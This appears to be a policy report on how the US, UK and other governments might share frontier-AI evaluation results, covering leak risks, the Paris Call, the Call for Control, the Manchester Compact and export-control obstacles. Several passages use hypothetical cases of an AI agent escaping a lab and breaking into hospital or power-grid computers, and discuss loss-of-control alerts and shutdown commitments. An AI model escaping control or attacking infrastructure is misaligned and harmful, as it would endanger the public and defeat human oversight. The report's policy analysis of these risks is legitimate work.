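The legitimacy argument for including more countries is that they are more likely to accept standards they helped to write. Few have had the chance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures showing that only seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, while 118 took part in none. Rich countries often write the standards and design the tests, which makes compliance more expensive for countries that develop later.

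These figures are good evidence of exclusion, but they concern AI governance in general and do not show that countries follow rules more closely if they helped write them. New members may also want a different agenda. In written consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first.

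*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts only Kenya and Singapore as Network members from the Global South, and argues that the institutes look for frontier dangers such as biological and cyber misuse while neglecting harm from AI systems already in use in poorer countries. On this view, adding members without changing what the institutes test would make the Network more representative but not much more useful to the new members. The criticism is somewhat too broad, since the Network's third exercise tested agents for fraud and data leaks in nine languages.

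### Leaks

The main argument against including more countries is that each additional recipient makes a dangerous finding more likely to leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the finding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with two recipients, nearly 10 per cent with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and about 26 per cent with 30. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and real recipients differ so much that one careless office could be a greater risk than 20 careful ones.

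Thurnherr argues that leaked results or elicitation methods could show attackers and rival developers what a model can do and how to get it to do it. After a leak, an institute could also lose the trust of the companies that supply its models. Thurnherr bases this argument on reasoning about incentives, not on past leaks from testing institutes. But the loss of trust is plausible, because developers can already choose to skip government tests.

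Secrecy is risky too, because if AISI tells nobody about a flaw in hospital software, hospitals cannot protect themselves from an attacker who finds it independently. The risk of sharing also depends on what is shared. For example, distributing AISI's free Inspect software more widely adds no risk.

### Agreement and leverage

Larger groups often settle for vaguer texts, because more governments have to accept every sentence. Some participants in the July discussion found the UN Dialogue, which was open to all 193 member states, abstract and high-level. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA similarly thought the Paris Call, which companies could also sign, was too weak.

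A group's size doesn't fully explain what its members can agree on. The US-UK memorandum has only two participants and creates no legal obligation either. The Network's ten members have published joint guidance on testing, while the seven G7 states have only promised to discuss how to compare risk assessments. The Network's members also agreed to keep working together despite their diverging national approaches, according to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. Technical methods seem easier to agree on than political commitments, even in a larger group.

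Sceptics can also argue that other countries would bring little leverage, because almost all frontier developers are in the US or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) accepts that a country with no frontier developer cannot regulate a model when it is created. But the country may still use its market, regulations or regional influence to affect how companies deploy the model and what they must prove about it.

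The EU's AI Act is the best evidence for this reply, because it lets the European Commission fine an American developer or restrict its model in Europe. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that governments can write safety conditions into their purchasing contracts, and that Europe can lead on checking AI systems without first building the best ones. But leverage over sales has limits. In June 2026, Washington cut off European users of two models despite the size of the European market.

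### A club of allies and the divide with China

Adding only allies could encourage other countries to turn to China. On the last day of the Evian summit, *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat had called for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. By late July, 29 countries had signed the agreement to create China's organisation. Some participants in the July discussion feared that this organisation and an American-led group on AI supply chains would further divide AI governance into two camps.

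The timing weakens the claim that the allies caused this. China proposed its organisation in 2025, a year before the Evian talks. The allies' cooperation also has not prevented talks with Beijing. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. A club of allies probably harms relations with countries that have not chosen a side more than it harms relations with China, especially if the club controls those countries' access to models.

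### Deciding what to share

Thurnherr suggests sorting information, rather than countries, by whether a leak would help someone build a more capable model or misuse one, and by whether the information is commercially or otherwise sensitive.

If the answer to both questions is no, the US and UK should share the material with the whole Network. This covers standards for testing and risk management, test software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results for models already on sale. They should not share pre-release results, access to unreleased models or companies' secrets with the whole Network, though they might still share them with a trusted ally.

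The drawback is that early results are also the most useful warnings. A government could sometimes avoid this problem by sending a short warning about the affected software without revealing how the model attacked it.

The table applies the arguments to three cases. The divisions are a matter of judgement, and sharing much of the material would still require the developer's consent.

| Material | Japan or Germany | India or Kenya | China |
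|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and software | Yes | Yes, with training | Only for tests that involve no dangerous knowledge |
| Summary scores | Yes | Yes | Published scores and urgent warnings |
| Full results | Yes, before release if urgent | For risks they can act on, once they have specialist staff | No |
| Transcripts | Vetted staff only | From low-hazard tests, such as fraud | No |
| Access to the model | For tests that add something new | For tests of safeguards in local languages | No special access |

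### A G7 state without a leading developer

Japan and Germany have a strong claim to detailed results. They have large financial systems to protect, long experience of handling allies' secrets, and officials who could act on a warning. Japan has a testing institute that found a weakness that tests in English had missed. Germany can influence developers through the EU. Neither country belongs to Five Eyes, so Britain would need another secure channel to send them the most sensitive findings.

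Germany and Italy are in the G7 but are represented in the Network, the main testing group, only through the EU. Both were potential members when the US launched the Network in May 2024, but neither became an initial member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Full membership for either would add little risk of leaks as long as the Network mainly shares methods.

Giving more countries access to unreleased models is harder to justify. A third or fourth government that repeats AISI's tests gives the developer more work and creates another copy of the model to protect. Access makes sense if the new tester can run different tests, such as attacks in Japanese, or if the first two institutes disagree.

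### India and Kenya

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Kenya was the Network's only African member and the only member without a dedicated AI safety institute. The paper proposes a continental institute to do testing and training. But a country can contribute before it has a large technical team, as Kenya did when its M-Pesa fraud tasks gave other testers a realistic scenario they might not have thought of.

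India is outside the Network, although it hosted the world's main AI summit in February 2026. At the summit, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, pointed out that organisations are rapidly introducing AI into critical sectors in countries with weak institutions (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for international cooperation and fair access to computing power and data. Offering test scores alone would not meet these requests.

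The two countries are well placed to test safeguards in their own languages. They could do much of this without special access, because the tests need a model with its safeguards on, which is what ordinary customers get. Britain or the US could start by providing software, training and some computing time, then share detailed results as local teams became able to use them. Details of how to make a weapon would be of little use for this work, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to exclude either country from it.

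### China

China is the hardest case. It has leading developers of its own, so no agreement on frontier models can cover the whole field without it, but it is also the country the US least wants to lose an advantage to. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* anticipated in 2024 that the US and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government.

China would have little published material to exchange. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of them had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those had one by launch, as China Economic Review (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. The companies may have done other tests privately. Chinese authorities are building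 their own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the concerns behind it, but these are not the dangers that AISI and CAISI worry about most.

The US and Britain need Chinese evaluation results less than they need American ones, because they can test Chinese open-weight models themselves. This advantage may shrink as Chinese companies, in the view of participants in the July discussion, become less open under commercial pressure and release models in stages.

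Bucknall and colleagues assess what rivals could safely work on together. They consider shared protocols and research on verification less risky than joint evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, without learning everything else about the system. Joint evaluations are riskier because the methods that draw out a model's full abilities in a test can also improve a product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tests, and some developers later built this into their models' standing instructions. A joint test could also give a rival privileged access to the model and the testing systems. Tests for bias or false statements are much less sensitive than tests of hacking.

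This kind of selective sharing has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Sharing a definition of a serious AI incident has the same advantages, unlike sharing a method for getting a model to hack a power station.

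Recent American policy follows roughly this division. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not mention exchanging test results or models. After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

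Broader cooperation faces resistance in both the US and China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. But in September an analyst at the research firm Omdia had described Beijing as "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also describes accusations of AI theft, which make any exchange of detailed test results unlikely. An incident channel would require less from both governments, since each could warn the other about an escaped agent without explaining how its best models work.

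## Which attempts to include more countries are under way?

Between September and November 2026, governments launched or proposed four schemes for wider cooperation on frontier AI: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a Canadian "technology stability board", the Paris Call and a British "Manchester Compact". The Hiroshima Friends Group, which dates from 2024, has kept growing, and the US and China have discussed warning each other of AI incidents. So far, none of these schemes commits a government to send another its full test results or to help it get access to an unreleased model.

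### Who signed the Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting behind the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, in person or by video. According to Stanciuc, they included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The US did not sign the Paris Call.

The lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Early press reports listed the same six. Government.nl, which published its copy the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine is probably the right number, because the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements and still being updated. The Canadian text also looks like a slightly earlier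 version, because it lacks the word "verification", which the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that need quick results.

Four of the nine states (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) belong to both the G7 and the Network of government testers. Finland and the Netherlands are already represented in the Network through the EU. Only Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone are new, since they are in neither group.

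The Dutch list has nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The Canadian list adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society groups. Neither list includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

### What the signatories promised to publish

The signatories' first commitment is to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories want to build on existing frameworks and see a role for the Network in making methods and results easier to compare and obtain in every region.

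They also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository, which could hold instructions for trying to make a model misbehave, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. This goes further than the G7's own texts, in which members promised only to discuss how to compare their risk assessments.

A standard format could make published results much more useful if it included the details that the Network's guidance asks testers to record. An official in Sierra Leone could then judge whether a difference in results between a Japanese test and a similar British one came from the language or the method. The signatories have not yet said what the format will contain.

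The signatories have not defined "non-sensitive", so each can decide for itself. Governments would presumably hold back transcripts of successful attacks, biology questions and methods of bypassing safeguards. A company might also call an embarrassing result commercially sensitive. The repository would then contain mostly test methods, software and summary scores. The signatories set no date for opening it and named no one to run or fund it.

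The repository would be public, so a country could use it without signing. Kenya and India would benefit even though neither is on the list. But the US would therefore gain no extra test results by joining, and a signatory could read what the others publish without publishing anything itself.

The declaration would do little for a government that wants early warning of what a new model can do. Its signatories set no deadline for publishing findings, and pre-release results are usually among the most sensitive. They also did not address foreign access to models, the allies' main complaint in June, apart from an opening line about AI that is "widely available to all".

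### What the companies promised

In the Paris Call's second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This requires only as much as the national standards do, and neither Britain nor the US has a mandatory standard for testing frontier models. The word "recognized" could become useful later, since it would let one country accept a standard that another had written.

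Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Two months before signing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. It could do the same again under this wording, because its existing arrangement with AISI is voluntary.

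The promise on shutdowns is firmer. Developers commit to have a way to stop any model operation they control, including during training and internal use. An outsider could check this by asking for a demonstration. The promise doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For those, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove the safeguards, and they want to preserve the benefits of open models for research. This is a cautious position for a group that includes Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend partly on open models.

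Governments recognise a need for clearer law on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They also commit to offer confidential channels for company employees and others to report serious risks without retaliation. A whistleblower could use these to tell a government about a dangerous result that a company had decided not to publish.

CeSIA, the French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, since two signatories could still draw opposite conclusions from the same score. But the nine governments would have found it much harder to agree on common limits than on a common format.

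### How firm is the promise of alerts?

The Paris Call's third commitment covers information-sharing, incident reporting and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They want to build on existing arrangements, such as those for cybersecurity, and to agree on how to classify incidents. The information would cover serious cyber incidents, cases in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. It could pass between companies, between governments, or from companies to governments.

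The Paris Call's detailed wording is much weaker than the heading. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have not agreed to report any particular incident, to report within a set time or to open a common alert centre. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test computers and broke into a Norwegian hospital's computers, the Call would not by itself require the company or its government to alert the Norwegian government.

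Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility. That can't include everyone at the meeting, because Bessent attended and the US did not sign. CAISI has no obligation, even a political one, to publish in the common format or contribute to the alert system. The American companies that signed committed only themselves, and the US government could still restrict what they share abroad.

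### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Its aim is to keep the most advanced AI models under human control, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

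Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at its launch. Besides European states, the countries include Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

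The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".
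- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

These requests are more ambitious than the Paris Call, whose signatories do not require testing before release and are only exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Call for Control is also the only one of these initiatives to mention capability thresholds, though its signatories do not propose any. If UN members created the institution, they would first have to agree on a threshold, and then on a test that could show when a model had reached it. If a model did reach it, the states would only be required to meet.

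But the leaders mostly ask other people to act. They address the request for "mandatory" testing to companies, so it is also unclear who would make it mandatory. A company can require its own staff to run tests, but only a government can impose a requirement that the company cannot drop. None of the signatories promises a new law, though the EU already has one.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed the idea of an international institution. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed that on-site inspectors test their systems. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called both ideas "excellent first steps" but wanted binding, independent oversight. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification, technology for checking how a country or company uses its AI chips. A future agreement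 between the US and China might depend on it, because neither would trust the other's word.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, five of the nine Paris states, had already signed the Call for Control at its launch. The Paris signatories listed the Call among the efforts they were building on. France, Japan and the UK joined only in Paris, perhaps because the Paris declaration committed them to less, although France also had reason to promote its own declaration.

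### Canada's technology stability board

BNN Bloomberg reported that Canadian minister Evan Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September, four days before he raised his proposed board with the G7. Neither the G20 nor the G7 has adopted his proposal, and the coordination group that the G7 considered in October would be much more modest than the board.

Its two best-known supporters seem to have different bodies in mind. Solomon wants a board that evaluates models before their release, whereas Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to watch for dangers to the world's financial system. That board makes recommendations, and its members review each other's progress, but it does not approve banks' products before they go on sale. National regulators supervise the banks and decide what to enforce.

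A board like Carney's could help AISI, CAISI and other institutes compare their methods, and point out when a country had fallen behind. It would need a small staff and no access to AI models. A board like Solomon's would need skilled testers, secure computers and a way to get unreleased models from American companies. It would also help countries without an institute much more, because they could rely on tests by a body in which they had a say.

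### The Hiroshima Friends Group

The Friends Group is the largest of these initiatives by membership. Japan's government listed 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026, more than a third of the UN's membership. The group began in May 2024, and countries join voluntarily to show that they support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process, according to 春夏冬.

The group gives its members a common starting point in the 2023 principles and code of conduct, but they do not test models or exchange results through it. A government without AI rules could copy the code's recommendation for outside testing into its own guidance or purchasing contracts.

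Japan runs a second group, the Partners Community, for companies and international organisations that support the Friends Group's work. It had 52 members in October 2026. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, and the Japanese company AI Assurance both joined that month. These partners could help new members learn how to assess a system, which many of them need more than early access to a frontier model.

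The G7's digital ministers have encouraged the group to expand further among developing countries. They also welcomed an action plan for the Hiroshima Process published in March 2026. Japan's plan to spread the G7's values through the group implies a less equal relationship than the Call for Control, whose first signatories included Kenya and South Africa. But Japan also wants to develop "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with countries in the Global South.

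春夏冬 doubts that a larger group will by itself lead to more reporting. Only 31 organisations had answered the latest questionnaire by October, which supports this doubt. The Friends Group shows that many countries will endorse general principles when membership requires little of them, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a duty to test models or report incidents.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

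Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, Britain still planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

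"Independent checks" is the part closest to evaluations, but the term is vague. If it means tests by public institutes, AISI could offer other countries its software and experience. If a company can satisfy it by hiring a private auditor, governments might learn no more than they do from the Hiroshima reports. "Disclosure" is also vague, since a developer could disclose an incident to the public, to its own government or to every G20 member.

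The G20's advantage is its broad membership, which includes the US, China and India, none of which signed the Paris Call, as well as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. Two members of the testers' Network, Kenya and Singapore, have no seats of their own. The G20's breadth will also make detailed promises difficult, because the group normally works by consensus and President Trump opposed global AI rules when he met Xi Jinping in November. Britain may get a short statement on human control that everyone can sign, or a fuller text that only some members support.

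Britain would also be asking for commitments that it has not yet made law itself. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that conflict with its partners', but AISI will enter the negotiations with no legal right to test models.

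### The US-China incident channel

The US made its proposal to China when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the proposal as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. China's state news agency mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI". Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel.

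George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. It may well be easier to copy than an agreement on testing, because a country can give a warning without handing over the model, its test scores or the methods that bring out its full abilities. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and started breaking into American power companies, for example, a useful warning would give the time of the escape, the addresses the agent was using, the kinds of system it was attacking and any known way to stop it.

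Such a warning could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because American officials who saw the attack but had heard nothing from Beijing might think China had ordered it. The US and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might cause a detonation.

The channel's weakness is that it would normally be used only after something had gone wrong, unlike an evaluation before release. It would also depend on each government finding out about incidents at home and being willing to admit them. The two countries have not publicly settled which incidents they would have to report or how quickly.

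### Membership and commitments compared

The US has signed neither of the two declarations of autumn 2026. It has been more willing to discuss incidents with China, where it can negotiate directly and keep its test results private. Canada has done the most to support wider cooperation, signing both declarations and proposing a new organisation. The table lists the initiatives from oldest to newest.

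| Initiative | Who has joined | Evaluations and standards | Incidents | Degree of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Friends Group, May 2024 | 69 countries and the EU | Support for the Hiroshima principles; no exchange of results | No alert system of its own | Voluntary support |
| Canada's technology stability board, September 2026 | Nobody yet; Canada has approached G7 and G20 governments | Evaluation of models before release | Not specified | Proposal |
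| US-China channel, September 2026 | US and China | None | Warnings of incidents that could affect national security | Agreement to set up a channel; details unsettled |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | Mandatory testing before release, common standards, a possible international institution | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Leaders "call for" action |
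| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list | Common framework, standard format for non-sensitive findings, public repository | Rapid alerts and common classification | "Agree to publish" findings; "recognize the value" of better incident reporting |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Nobody yet; Britain will seek G20 support | Independent checks | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Plan |

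## What stands in the way of a formal agreement, and what designs would help?

The US and the UK could turn their 2024 memorandum into a binding agreement and let other countries join. They would first have to deal with domestic law, secrecy rules, company contracts, export controls and a US government that opposes new international bodies for AI. Careful drafting could remove some of these obstacles, but others depend on who governs the US.

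### Treaties and statutes

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 votes when all 100 take part. A minority can therefore defeat a treaty that most senators support, as happened in 2012, when the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on disability rights.

Britain's procedure is easier for a government with a majority. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can then ratify it unless either house votes against it. The House of Commons can keep blocking ratification by voting against the treaty again, while the House of Lords can only make ministers explain why they still want to ratify it. But a treaty doesn't change British law by itself, so if ministers promised that every British developer would submit its models to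 AISI, they would still need an act of Parliament to make the developers do it.

A memorandum avoids most of this. Officials can negotiate it quickly, amend it by exchanging letters and keep the text private, as the two governments did with the full 2024 memorandum. The UN Charter, by contrast, requires member states to register their treaties, which the UN then publishes. A memorandum also suits institutes that could not guarantee they would keep a firmer commitment.

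Neither AISI nor CAISI has its own statute, so a future minister or commerce secretary could close the office responsible for carrying out an agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving AISI the power to compel companies would require legislation.

Several American bills would give CAISI a firmer basis. A Republican and a Democratic senator proposed one in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee unanimously approved another in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The committee's bill has five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

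The June draft of the committee's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would let CAISI's director "share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This would explicitly permit CAISI to work with AISI but not require it to, and the permission would expire after five years. The draft also limits CAISI to 15 hires under a special procedure for technical experts. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered amendments to remove that limit and to raise the centre's funding from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew both. Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

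### A binding core

The US can enter a binding international agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make an executive agreement on matters already within the president's authority, or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses. The US and Britain could use an executive agreement to form a small core group with binding duties, and other countries could join a voluntary outer group. Core members would accept only duties that governments can perform themselves. These might include warning each other of a severe finding within a fixed time, protecting each other's information, and consulting before restricting a partner's access to a model. The outer group would exchange methods and published results.

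US-UK cooperation on nuclear weapons provides a precedent. British and American scientists worked together on the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt, but Congress ended most of the sharing with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1958, after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb, Congress relaxed the law and the two governments signed a binding Mutual Defence Agreement. The agreement, which is still in force, did not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, although Congress could have blocked it.

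The history supports a binding core, but it also shows that the US wanted weapons knowledge in return, and Britain got its agreement once it had some to exchange. AISI's test results are valuable to the US, but probably less so than British frontier models would be.

A binding core would give Britain modest protection. The US would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, so a duty to consult could not have prevented the export order of June 2026. But that duty would have given Britain a chance to object first and given the State Department the formal say it lacked. A one-year notice period for leaving would also help, because a new president or prime minister could not end the exchange immediately.

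### Secrets that belong to someone else

A government that shares intelligence through Five Eyes controls who else can see it, and the same rule would apply to any classified test result. If AISI combined a classified CAISI result with British findings in a report, Britain would need American consent before showing that report to Japan. A report with material from three governments would need consent from all three. The problem may grow, because CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

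Governments could reduce the problem by sorting material into three tiers:

- **Inner tier.** The institutes that test the model exchange full results and transcripts.
- **Middle tier.** Governments with secure channels, and officials who can act on a warning, learn what kind of danger the testers found, how sure they are and what protective steps make sense.
- **Outer tier.** All cooperating countries, and eventually the public, receive test methods and a summary that would not help an attacker.

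The originator would write all three versions at the start and mark who may receive each, so nobody would have to request permission during an emergency. Intelligence agencies already do something similar with "tearlines", which separate the secret part of a report from a shorter version that the recipient may pass on. Five Eyes members have also issued public warnings together. According to the Cabinet Office, their cybersecurity partnership called on organisations in June 2026 to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI.

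The middle tier could include countries outside the Five Eyes. Britain and Japan, for example, have had a treaty on protecting each other's classified information since 2014. Their testing institutes would still need secure computers and vetted staff, but not a new legal basis for every exchange.

Tiers should work well for sharing warnings but less well for science, because a country that receives only the middle tier's version of a finding cannot check it. Officials may also put too much in the most restricted tier, since they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for withholding information. The agreement could require them to give a written reason for using that tier and to review the decision after, say, 90 days. By then a developer may have fixed a software weakness, and its details could move to a less restricted tier, though instructions for dangerous biological work would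 have to stay in the most restricted one.

### Getting a developer's consent in advance

Test reports also contain developers' commercial secrets. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. In Britain, a company could sue for breach of confidence. An official who is unsure what a contract allows therefore has a strong reason not to share the report.

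The House bill would protect developers further. Information they gave CAISI could not become public without their consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate them. But the bill places no such limit on foreign governments. A developer might worry that CAISI would tell AISI about a weakness, AISI would tell the European Commission, and the Commission would impose a fine. The simplest way to avoid that risk would be to tell CAISI less.

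AISI, CAISI and their partners could put the same consent clause in all their contracts. It might work like this:

- Summary findings go automatically to a list of partner institutes.
- Full results go to institutes that have accepted the same confidentiality terms. The developer has five working days to object, and only on listed grounds, such as a trade secret.
- If a finding points to serious and imminent harm, the institute can warn listed governments immediately and tell the developer at the same time.
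- Recipients need permission to pass the material on, and cannot use it as evidence against the developer in a regulatory case.

The institutes could publish the standard clause even if they kept the rest of each contract private. Outsiders would then know what governments can normally tell each other.

The timing of developers' consent to share results matters most. When the American testing company Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISI's predecessor, it said developers could test a model once and share the results with a global network of institutes "if desired". That would avoid repeated tests, but it would also let a developer share good results and keep bad ones private. To prevent this, a standard clause would require developers to consent before anyone knew the result.

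Companies have some reason to accept the clause, because they would negotiate one set of terms instead of several and get clearer protection for their secrets. It also needs no legislation, which makes it one of the easiest designs to try. But companies could still withhold their next model, so governments might have to begin with weaker terms than they wanted.

### When sharing becomes an export

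Whether sharing AI material counts as an export under American law depends on the material. If it does count, the material also determines whether the export needs a licence, since most American exports do not.

| Material sent from the US to Britain | Does sharing it count as an export? | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Published test methods, software and results | No, the rules generally exclude published information | No |
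| Model weights | Almost certainly | Only if the Commerce Department imposes a requirement, for example by letter |
| Remote access to a model | Disputed | Not if the department's older advice still holds |
| Transcripts with dangerous technical detail | Possibly, if they contain controlled technology | Depends on the technology and the destination |

Weights are the clearest case because the recipient gets the model itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled some weights, but the government never enforced it. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

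Remote access is harder to classify. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the department's older view that cloud services fall outside export rules to three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Those opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026, when it took the opposite position in its letter to Anthropic. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which the law firm takes as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

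Export controls could also restrict the sharing of test results. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model could be controlled "technology" if the information in it is needed to develop a controlled item. Most answers would not qualify, but a transcript from a biology test might. American rules restrict technology for producing certain pathogens, but they generally do not require a licence on those grounds for members of the Australia Group, whose governments coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. Britain and Japan belong to the group, but Kenya and Singapore do not.

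Controls on chips could affect testers as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers. Singapore ran many of the Network's joint tests. Its testers could still rent computing power from an American company in Singapore, but if a Singaporean organisation wanted its own chips, the exporter would first need a licence.

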